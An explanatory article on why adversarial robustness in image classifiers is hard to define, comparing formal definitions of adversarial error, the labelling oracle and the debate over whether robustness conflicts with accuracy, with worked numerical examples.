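# Why robustness to adversarial inputs is hard to define

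## The goal of robustness and the terms needed to state it

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers developed most of the vocabulary by studying image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier can do very well on the standard test and still fail on pictures that people find easy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its accuracy drops to 0% if an attacker may alter each picture slightly, often by too little for people to notice.

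### What test accuracy measures

The 94.78% is the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that it classifies correctly. To measure it, developers collect labelled pictures and randomly set some aside as test data. An algorithm uses the rest, the training data, to adjust the network's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. As Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, this method traditionally assumes that every example in both sets comes independently from a single source, or distribution. Under that assumption, clean accuracy is a good predictor of performance on new pictures from the same distribution, but test pictures tend to be tidier than those a network meets in real use. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model of the time tagged the picture only as "material". Goodfellow's family were also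 unsure what it was, but they could tell it was fruit, and apple was their top guess.

An out-of-distribution input is one that the source of the training data would rarely or never produce. The boundary is loose, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes "a continuum of interpretations". A familiar object in fog may qualify, and so may an object that fits none of the model's labels. Distribution shift means that the data a model meets differ as a whole from the data it learned from, which can happen without an attacker. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, mention a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at grading diabetic eye disease. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the eye photographs because clinics had taken them in poor light. Newer models also fail, without any tampering,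 at tasks people do well. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six leading models solved 10.6% of a set of visual tasks, such as counting the regions in a picture, while three people averaged 96.1%.

Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks the assumption that test inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the training data. The inputs no longer resemble the training data, because the attacker looks for unusual ones, and they are no longer independent, because an attacker who finds one input that the model gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. A model with 99% accuracy on clean inputs then has a 100% error rate for as long as the attacker keeps submitting that input.

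To call a change to a picture "small", one needs a distance between pictures. A digital image is a list of numbers. The images in CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, and each number takes one of 256 levels. Researchers rescale the levels to run from 0 to 1, so that one level is a step of 1/255. The most common distance for these pictures, written L∞, is the largest difference at any single number. A radius of ε = 8/255 therefore lets an attacker move every one of the 3,072 values by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, and none of them further. A change to a real input that stays within such a radius is a bounded perturbation. If x is the picture, c* its correct label and f the classifier, the attacker wants a change δ such that

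f(x + δ) ≠ c* and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which no such δ exists. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the pictures for which none succeeds. Salvatore and colleagues note that the result is only an upper bound on the true figure, because somebody may find a better attack.

### The labelling oracle

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal of robustness using a labelling oracle, an imaginary device that returns the correct label for any input. For handwritten digits, the oracle returns a digit from 0 to 9, or ⊥ ("garbage") if the image shows no digit. In practice, the oracle is people who look at the image and record which digit they see, if any. A robust classifier agrees with the oracle on average over ordinary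 data, and also on any rare or out-of-distribution input to which the oracle gives a label. This goal differs from both clean accuracy and robust accuracy. It covers images that an attacker has slightly altered, but also many others, because datasets are often cleaned-up selections that leave out many images whose labels people would agree on.

The goal as Tramèr and colleagues word it leaves out inputs that the oracle rejects, so it does not count a classifier's mistakes on them. This omission is larger than it may seem. Salvatore and colleagues sampled pictures to which their network assigned a given class with over 90% probability, and estimated that those pictures vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Many of the pictures the network labels as cats look like noise to a person. A classifier that can only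 output one of ten class names must get the noise-like pictures wrong, because it cannot answer "none of these".

There is no known formula for the oracle's answer. Such a formula would already be a perfect classifier, and nobody would need to train another. People can supply the answer instead, but only for a few inputs. Within the usual radius, each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture can move up to eight levels up or down, which gives it up to 17 settings. A picture has 3,072 colour values, so it can have up to 17 to the power 3,072 altered versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. An attack tries only some of these, repeatedly adjusting the image based on the classifier's output. Someone searching this way for disagreements between a classifier and people would have to ask people to label every image they tried.

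In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to search for images on which two classifiers disagree. It could examine up to 11,000 candidates in each of 2,688 main runs, or nearly 30 million images in total. People judged only the 1,008 images that the team selected at the end, with ten people judging each image.

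Researchers usually get around this difficulty by copying the original input's label to the altered one, so that no person has to check it. If a photograph shows a cat and the change to it is small enough, they assume that the altered photograph still shows a cat. Goodfellow recommends this procedure only for basic research. He says the radius, which limits the size of the change, should be as large as possible without altering the class, because the aim is to test a model on as much of the input space as can be labelled without further human work. A common misunderstanding is that the radius is meant to keep the change invisible.

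Goodfellow also objects to treating human perception as the definition of truth. He regards people as the best available approximation in object recognition, but they make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, and he would like a machine that is harder to fool. The objection is strongest where something other than perception settles the answer. Whether a program is malware, for example, depends on what it does, not how it looks. For photographs of everyday things, human judgment is a usable if slightly imprecise standard, because there is seldom a better one and people are fairly consistent even on strange pictures. When Reznik and colleagues asked participants to choose between two labels for artificial images, the majority choice of the other participants matched a given person's choice about 85% of the time. Four classifiers trained to resist bounded perturbations matched it only about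 half the time, on images built to make each of them disagree with another model.

### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

The practice of testing small changes dates to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues used a classifier's gradient to search for changes that would make it mislabel images it had handled correctly. The gradient shows how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. They found changes that were too slight for people to see but still produced a wrong label, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Other networks often mislabeled the same images, including networks with a different design or different training data. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar gradient-based attacks earlier that year.

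*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a change too small to see can greatly alter a model's output because many small effects add up. It starts with a simple model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Every change increases the total, which rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and a radius ε of 8/255, the total rises by about 96m, as much as if 96 inputs with average-sized weights had moved across their full range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The paper argues that neural networks behave enough like this model to share its weakness. A digit classifier of a type with a test error of 0.94% mislabelled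 89.4% of the images that Goodfellow and colleagues altered by this method. They used a larger radius of 0.25, but people can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are nearly pure black and white.

This work gave "adversarial example" its narrow meaning, a small change that makes a model fail on an input it had handled correctly. Current papers still use this meaning. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines the term by small perturbations that people cannot perceive, and *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes a definition of this kind as often the most intuitive and widely accepted.

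The broad meaning doesn't require a starting picture. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to fool a model into a wrong output. Goodfellow, who coined the term while co-writing Szegedy's paper, came to prefer this definition, while acknowledging that the field has no agreed one. The apple in the mesh bag counts because Goodfellow deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. Failed attempts also count, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt the broad meaning because, for security, it matters that an adversary supplied the input, whether or not it resembles anything else. "Adversarial input"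 is the plainer name for any input in this broad class, and a bounded perturbation is one of many ways to produce one.

Most experiments use the narrow meaning, largely because it is easier to work with. Tramèr and colleagues write the broad one as f(x*) ≠ O(x*), where O is the oracle, and say that it has proven difficult to use, since every check requires the oracle's answer. The narrow version replaces the oracle with a distance measurement, so a computer can calculate robust accuracy without a person involved. However, it covers only pictures close to those that already have labels, and it relies on the assumption that no change within the radius alters what a picture shows.

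Even so, an oracle is still needed in some cases. *Get Global Guarantees* describes two neighbouring inputs that receive different outputs. Each can be reached from the other by a small change that flips the output, and the distance is the same in both directions, so identifying the adversarial one requires knowing which output is correct.

### What a definition has to specify

Freiesleben and Grote offer a general form for all such definitions. They consider a claim that a model is robust incomplete unless it specifies what the model is robust to. A complete claim includes a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (which changes to the modifier are in scope) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). The target is robust if no intervention within the domain shifts it by more than the tolerance. In symbols, d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in the domain,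 where T is the target, d measures how far it has moved, α is the tolerance, and do(M) = m means someone sets the modifier M to the value m.

For the network with 94.78% clean accuracy, the target is its accuracy, the modifier is the set of images it receives, and the domain is every change of up to 8/255. Its accuracy falls to zero, so the network fails at any reasonable tolerance. For a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the domain might be images from other makes of X-ray machine, with no attacker involved. The tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would set it lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They consider good accuracy on ordinary test data necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They are wary of the popular phrase "out-of-distribution generalization" because it specifies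 neither the distribution nor the acceptable drop in performance.

They leave the choice of domain to the user because a universal domain generally makes little sense, since every model does worse under some conditions. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible datasets. The theorems seem to conflict with Tramèr and colleagues' goal of robustness on everything the oracle can label, but they do not rule it out. As Goodfellow and Papernot observe, the theorems apply only to someone who assumes nothing about the structure of the problem, and positing an oracle assumes one particular labelling, which people already carry out. The goal is therefore still open, although nobody can test it in full.

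The account does not separately specify whose judgement decides what is correct. When the target is accuracy, that judgement is part of the target. If the target is only the model's output, a classifier that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust. A definition therefore has to specify whose judgement counts, as well as what should stay stable and under which changes.

Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a result that shows why stability alone is inadequate. Suppose that whenever a classifier labels a realistic image a 2, it also labels every realistic image within some fixed distance ε a 2. Suppose also that any realistic image can be morphed into any other through a series of realistic images, which Hornischer considers plausible but does not insist on. If the classifier labels one image a 2 but not another, a chain of realistic images connects the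 two in steps shorter than ε. Because the first image is labelled a 2, the second must be too, and so on to the last, which is a contradiction. The classifier must therefore label every realistic image a 2 or none of them. Robust accuracy avoids this problem only because researchers check the neighbourhoods of a limited set of test images and accept a score below 100%. A useful classifier has to change its label somewhere, and the distance alone does not determine where.

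Hornischer extends the framework to language models, where two prompts might count as relevantly similar if they are synonymous. Somebody must then judge both whether the prompts mean the same thing and whether the reply is acceptable.

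## Theory: three formal definitions of an adversarial error

An attacker changes an input x into a nearby input x', and the classifier f gives an answer, f(x'). To decide whether the attack worked, researchers compare that answer with another one, but they have not all compared it with the same thing. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use by this choice. Let c(x) be the correct label of x, the answer that the labelling oracle would give. An attack on x succeeds if some x' within the allowed radius meets the condition:

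- **Prediction change:** f(x') ≠ f(x). The answer differs from the model's own answer on the original input.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x') ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the correct label of the original input.
- **Error region:** f(x') ≠ c(x'). The answer differs from the correct label of the altered input.

### What each definition requires

Prediction change compares the model's answers on the original and altered inputs, so it requires only the model. Diochnos and colleagues trace this definition to Szegedy and colleagues (2013). It is also common in verification, where researchers try to prove that no successful attack exists. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues call a classifier "stable" on an input if no permitted change alters its answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer is stable on every input, so they call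 a classifier robust on an input only if it is both stable and correct there.

The corrupted instance definition gets its name from the idea that the attacker has corrupted the input and the classifier should still recover the original's label. It requires one label for each test input, which a test set already contains. Calzavara and colleagues' "stable and correct" is the same test, because the permitted changes include making no change. Researchers usually use this definition to measure robust accuracy, and the usual method of training robust classifiers, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed, also uses it.

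The error-region definition requires knowing the correct label of every altered input the attacker could produce. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) says error region is typically not measurable for this reason and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. Error region is mainly for theorists, who can specify the correct labels for a problem they invent. It is also the closest of the three definitions to Tramèr and colleagues' goal of agreement with the oracle.

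The three definitions agree under two assumptions. If no permitted change alters the correct label, corrupted instance and error region are the same condition. If the model is also right on every original input, prediction change is equivalent to both. Researchers who copy a picture's label to its altered versions make the first assumption, which is often reasonable for small changes to clear photographs. Diochnos and colleagues accept the other definitions as approximations to error region when the label of x' is unavailable, but they object to treating an approximation as the definition.

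### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a number. The correct label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it, but the model has learned to put the boundary at 0.2. An attacker may move any input by up to 0.3.

The model is correct at x = 0.4, but the attacker can move the input to 0.15, where the model outputs "negative" even though the number is still positive. This is an error under all three definitions.

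At x = −0.2 the model is right again, and the attacker can move the input anywhere from −0.5 to 0.1. The model answers "negative" across this whole range, so its prediction never changes and always matches the original input's label. But the correct answer at 0.1 is "positive", so the model is wrong there, and only the error-region definition counts this mistake. It is an invariance error, in which the model keeps its answer although the correct one has changed.

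Suppose the model is instead perfect, switching at exactly 0, and x = 0.25. The attacker can move the input to −0.05, where the model correctly answers "negative". This is an error under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, because the answer is no longer "positive". It is not an error under the error-region definition, which only counts answers that are wrong for the moved input, so no attack on a perfect model can produce one.

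If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the share on which an attack succeeds is easy to work out:

| Model | Wrong with no attack | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0 (perfect) | 0% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Switches at 0.2 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 65% |

The constant classifier ranks first under prediction change, and neither that definition nor corrupted instance distinguishes the perfect model from the flawed one. The differences are so big because the radius in this example is large compared with the distances that matter. With a radius of 0.01, the perfect model would have an error of 1% under corrupted instance, and the flawed model about 11%.

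### Risk at a radius and distance to an error

The percentages in the table are risks: they fix a radius r and give the share of inputs on which an attack within that radius succeeds. For error region,

Risk(r) = Pr[ some x' with d(x, x') ≤ r has f(x') ≠ c(x') ],

where d is the distance between inputs. The alternative is to ask how far the attacker must move a typical input before an error occurs, and to average that distance over all inputs. Diochnos and colleagues reserve the word "robustness" for this average. A high risk is bad and a high robustness is good.

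Average distance and risk at a fixed radius can rank models differently. Suppose every input to model A is 0.3 away from an error, while half the inputs to model B are already errors and the other half are 0.6 away. The average distance is 0.3 for both. At a radius of 0.2, the risk is 0% for A and 50% for B. At a radius of 0.4, it is 100% for A and 50% for B. The average distance combines the results at all radii. When distance is a whole number of changes, the average distance equals the sum, over r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of 1 − Risk(r), the share of inputs with no error within radius r.

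The choice of definition also affects the average distance. On the line, the average distance to a prediction change is 0.50 for the perfect model and 0.52 for the flawed one, so the flawed model looks slightly more robust. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the averages are 0.50 and 0.51. Under the error-region definition, the flawed model's average is 0.41, while the perfect model's is infinite because it has no errors to reach.

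Both measures assume an attacker who finds the worst change. Wang and colleagues propose averaging over random changes instead, for uses where the disturbance comes from a source such as a hospital's imaging equipment. They compare two networks. On 80% of scans, no permitted change can fool the first network, but random noise often fools it on the rest. The second withstands 95% of random disturbances overall. They prefer the second for a hospital with noisy equipment and no attacker, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans than the first.

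### How few changes reach an error

Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition to prove a limit on the robustness of every imperfect classifier, for one idealised kind of input. Each input is a string of n bits, all strings are equally likely, and distance is the number of bits changed. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings and n is large, an attacker who may change about 1.17√n bits can turn half of all strings into errors, and 2.34√n bits are enough for 99%. This holds for any correct labelling. For strings of 10,000 bits, the attacker needs to change 117 bits for half and 234 for 99%, which is about 1% and 2% of each string.

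The proof starts with the arrangement that makes errors hardest to reach, which is to pack them as tightly as possible. By a known theorem about bit strings, the tightest arrangement is a ball, meaning all strings within some number of changes of a single central string. If the center is all zeros, the ball contains the strings with the fewest ones. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the 1% of strings with the fewest ones have fewer than about 4,884. If those are the errors, a string with 5,000 ones is about 117 changes from the nearest error. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, so half are within about 117 changes of an error. Any other arrangement of the same number of errors leaves at least as many strings within that distance.

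This limit does not hold under the other definitions. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 1% of strings, and a classifier always answers "no". Its prediction-change risk is zero at every radius because its prediction never changes. Its corrupted-instance risk stays at 1% because the other 99% of original strings are labeled "no", which is always the classifier's answer. Its error-region risk still climbs to 50% and then 99% as the radius grows, because the attacker can turn "no" strings into "yes" strings and the classifier still answers "no".

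Diochnos and colleagues studied how much the definitions can differ for a classifier learned by an ordinary algorithm. Their classifiers were rules of the form "answer yes if all the bits on this list are 1". They prove that the average distance to a prediction change is about half the length of the learned list. The average distance to an error also grows with the length of the learned list under the corrupted-instance definition, but under the error-region definition it grows with the length of the learned list or the correct list, whichever is shorter.

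In their experiments the strings had 100 bits, and the algorithm started with all 100 on its list and removed any bit that was 0 in a "yes" example. When the correct list had 20 bits or more, "yes" strings were so rare that the 7,232 training examples almost never included one, so the algorithm removed nothing. Its rule was still almost perfectly accurate, because the correct answer for nearly every string was "no". To change the rule's output to "yes", an attacker had to change every 0 to a 1, about 50 bits on average. With a correct list of 20 bits, the attacker could make the rule wrong by changing only the zeros on that list, about 10 bits. Prediction change and corrupted instance therefore overstated the distance to a real error about fivefold. A different algorithm, which keeps its lists short, produced rules for which the three measures nearly agreed, so the size of the gap depends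 on the model as well as the problem.

Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much the limit means for photographs, which are nothing like random bit strings. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the limit, with looser constants, to many other distributions, including any in which the parts of the input are independent of one another. In all of these distributions, any set containing half of the probability lies close to almost everything else. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether images have this property. They also consider the definitions interchangeable in natural settings such as image classification, which limits the practical importance of the bit-string example.

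Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, restates the three definitions for classical and quantum classifiers. Each definition yields an average loss, a probability of passing under a given perturbation, and a smallest distance at which the model fails, so "robustness" can refer to nine quantities. Liu attributes some claims in the literature that only seem contradictory to confusion between these quantities. Liu also separates "relevant" perturbations, which change the true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which do not. A good model should respond only to the relevant ones. But Liu mostly works with corrupted instance and prediction change, since the true class of a perturbed input is usually unavailable.

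Liu gives a formula that connects three of these quantities when the classes are balanced. If A is ordinary accuracy and S is the share of inputs on which the prediction survives the perturbation, accuracy on the perturbed inputs is A(2S − 1) + (1 − S). With A and S both at 90%, this gives 82%. For two classes, the formula is correct if the perturbation flips right and wrong answers at the same rate. But an attacker has no reason to flip wrong answers. If all the flipped answers had been right, accuracy would fall to 80%, even with balanced classes. Robust accuracy therefore depends on which answers change, as well as on accuracy and stability.

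### The claim that robustness conflicts with accuracy

Researchers noticed early that classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs tend to lose some accuracy on unaltered ones. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 classifiers of everyday photographs and finds that smaller changes are enough to fool the more accurate ones. It attributes its apparent disagreement with another team's conclusion to different definitions of robustness. Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict also depends on the definition.

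The usual quantity in this debate is the robust risk,

R = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

Here y is the label that came with x, and L is a loss, a number that is larger for worse answers. R is the average over inputs of the loss under the most harmful change δ to each input. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is one minus robust accuracy. This is the corrupted-instance definition, because y remains the label of the original x whatever δ is.

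Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split this risk into ordinary error and "boundary error", which is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The flawed model on the line had a robust error of 30%, made up of 10% ordinary and 20% boundary error. Their training method, TRADES, has a separate penalty for each part. The boundary penalty compares the model's answer on x' with its answer on x, so it uses the prediction-change definition to improve a score based on the corrupted-instance definition.

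Zhang and colleagues also construct an extreme case of the conflict. They divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals of width ε and alternate the correct label from one interval to the next. A perfect classifier has an ordinary error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of an interval with the other label. A constant classifier has 50% on both, and no classifier has a lower robust error. But every successful attack on the perfect classifier moves the input into an interval where the classifier's new answer is correct. Under the error-region definition, the perfect classifier therefore has zero risk, and the conflict disappears.

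*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a harder case, because the attacker's changes are tiny compared with the natural variation in the data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features varies randomly around a mean of ηy with a standard deviation of 1, where η is very small.

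Let d be 10,000 and η be 2/√d, or 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d, or 0.01, and leaves the mean at 0.02 in the direction of the label. The mean is now two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is correct 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

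An attacker who may shift each feature by 2η, or 0.04, moves every weak feature towards the wrong label. The average of the weak features is then centred at 0.02 in the wrong direction, so its sign is correct only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature is almost unaffected, since a shift of 0.04 cannot turn +1 into −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues use a slightly larger mean for each weak feature, 3/√d, which makes the average's sign correct over 99% of the time before the attack and under 1% after it.

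They also prove that no combination of features avoids this problem. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − a has robust accuracy of at most 19a. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. This is because an attack creates inputs that also occur naturally, but with the opposite label. Consider an input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features, taken together, indicate −1. Without an attacker, such an input usually comes from class −1 and the strong feature is wrong, but with an attacker, it usually comes from class +1 and the attacker has shifted the weak features. The classifier must give the same answer in both cases because the inputs look the same. More data would not help, since the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the distribution.

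The theorem is sound, but it too depends on keeping the original label. Someone who knew the distribution perfectly but saw only the shifted inputs would assign most of them to the other class. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict only if the correct label is the class the input came from. If it is instead the most probable label given what the input now looks like, the most accurate classifier makes no errors under attack. For photographs, Tsipras and colleagues mean the original class, because the shift is small enough that a person would still see the same object. A model that relies on weak features is then using something people ignore. Their invented problem has no comparable human judgment to determine which label is correct.

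### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image data differs from the data in this problem. If two pictures from different classes are more than 2ε apart, no altered picture can lie within ε of both, so a classifier need not choose between them. They measured the L∞ distance from each picture to the nearest one with a different label in four standard datasets.

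| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap between test and training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues found that pictures with different labels are more than twice the attacker's radius apart in every dataset they tested, although they had to leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures with different labels differ by 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one colour value, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

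They then prove that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. An original picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change smaller than r, the picture is less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier gives the same answer. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, because any combination of weak features can occur under either label.

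This shows that accuracy and robust accuracy do not conflict on the pictures in these datasets. It does not rule out a conflict for all the pictures that the datasets are meant to represent, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Wide gaps between samples are weak evidence about the full distribution, because they are normal when inputs have thousands of dimensions. Suppose we drew 60,000 examples from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues with d = 10,000. With that many random features, every two examples with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, a hundred times the attacker's 0.04. The sample would pass the separation test more easily than any of the real datasets, even though the conflict provably exists in that problem.

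The classifier in the proof also depends on knowing every possible member of each class, which nobody does. Yang and colleagues regard the proof as evidence that a good classifier exists and that current training methods fail to find it. Robustly trained networks did much better on their training pictures than on new ones, which suggests a problem with learning from limited data. On SVHN, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Both could not have risen under a strict trade-off, so at least part of the observed trade-off comes from the training.

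Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated the common argument that people prove a robust and accurate image classifier is possible. On some benchmarks, people score below the best models, perhaps because the models pick up faint patterns that people ignore. Robust training would then stop the models from using those patterns and lower their scores, even if some unknown classifier could score as well without them.

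### Changing the definition to remove the conflict

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the problem lies in the robust risk itself. Instead of single labels, they compare p(x), the true probabilities of the labels for input x, with q(x), the model's probabilities. The usual robust training objective penalises the largest difference between p(x) and q(x') for any x' near x. Suppose that x is a cat with probability 90%, and that a slightly blurrier x' nearby is a cat with probability 80%. A model that gives 80% at x' is right, but the objective penalises it for not giving 90%. The true probabilities are therefore not the best solution to the objective, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox. Training pushes the model towards probabilities that vary too little from one input to the next.

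The replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares p(x') with q(x'), in effect applying the error-region definition to probabilities. A model that reproduces the true probabilities has an error of zero, so perfect accuracy and perfect robustness coincide.

The difficulty with error region returns at once, because nobody knows p(x'). Pang and colleagues get around it with a bound. If the measure of difference is a true distance, so that going from A to B via C is never shorter than going directly, then

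|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C,

where R is the usual robust error and C is the average, over inputs, of the most that the true probabilities change within the radius. C depends on the data and not on the model. Reducing R at first reduces SCORE too, but once R falls below C, reducing it further pushes the lower limit on SCORE back up. In a one-dimensional example with C of about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at roughly the point where R passed that value. Pang and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for why robust training often gives worse results if it continues for too long.

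In practice, Pang and colleagues keep the usual objective and only replace its measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the squared error, for which a related bound holds. On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 81.47% to 83.50%. Robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, went from 49.14% to 49.44%. For a larger network trained with extra, artificially generated pictures, clean accuracy rose more, from 85.97% to 88.61%, again with almost the same robust accuracy, though its training differed in other ways too. The results show that part of the accuracy loss was avoidable, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind the change, since a different loss function can help for many reasons. Pang and colleagues still expect some trade-off while training data are limited.

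For testing, Pang and colleagues go back to single labels and assume that the most probable label is the same everywhere within the radius. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions then coincide, so they can use the standard robust accuracy. Their definition therefore corrects for small shifts in the true probabilities between neighbouring pictures, but it does not affect the score when a permitted change turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another, because they assume that this never happens.

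## Theory: why no simple distance matches human judgement

Robust accuracy is meaningful only if no change within the radius alters what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no radius is right for pixel distances, because any radius is too small for some changes and too large for others.

### Two kinds of error

Let f be a classifier, O the labelling oracle and x a picture that f labels correctly. An attacker replaces x with x*, which lies within the radius ε. Two things can go wrong:

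- **Sensitivity error:** f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x).
- **Invariance error:** f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) is a real label, not ⊥.

A classifier that labels a slightly noisy 3 as an 8 makes a sensitivity error. If someone redraws the 3 as a 5 and the classifier still labels it a 3, it makes an invariance error. Standard tests check only for sensitivity errors.

The idea of an invariance error comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which puts no limit on the size of the change. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns a photograph's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as scores for the 1,000 possible classes, and does not use the rest. They combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network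 in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. The network classified reasonably well for its time, and a gradient-based search produced similar pictures for a conventional network. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to choose the right label but not for using all the available evidence.

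Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change because the definition is otherwise too easy to satisfy. If a model misreads an ordinary 3 as an 8, that 3 is an invariance error for every 8 the attacker might have started from. Jacobsen and colleagues had similarly noticed that, without a limit, the same wrong answer is a sensitivity error relative to one starting picture and an invariance error relative to another. The two kinds of error are distinct only if a distance determines which starting pictures are close.

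### When a distance agrees with the oracle

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different one. In symbols, whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

Pixel distances do not match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple and measured the change with the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. They then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original, and the noise was invisible. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, since covering a small object changes few pixels. The problem also arises with L∞, the largest change to any pixel value. A well-chosen change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and shower curtains are another class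 in the dataset, while a random change of that size does not affect what the image shows.

Alignment is a strict requirement even for very simple tasks. Suppose again that inputs are numbers, and the correct label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it. The number 0.1 is closer to −0.1 than to 0.9, so the ordinary distance between numbers is misaligned.

This misalignment forces a choice between a radius that is too small and one that is too large. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label, which is 0.1 for the number 0.1. A model that is robust only at a smaller radius may still be wrong at 0.9, because the guarantee does not reach that far. A model that is robust at a radius of 0.2 and correctly answers "positive" at 0.1 must also answer "positive" at −0.05, which is wrong. The same argument applies to pictures under any misaligned distance.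 A good model may avoid the errors that a small radius allows, but a large radius makes errors certain because the model must keep its answer past the point where the correct label changes.

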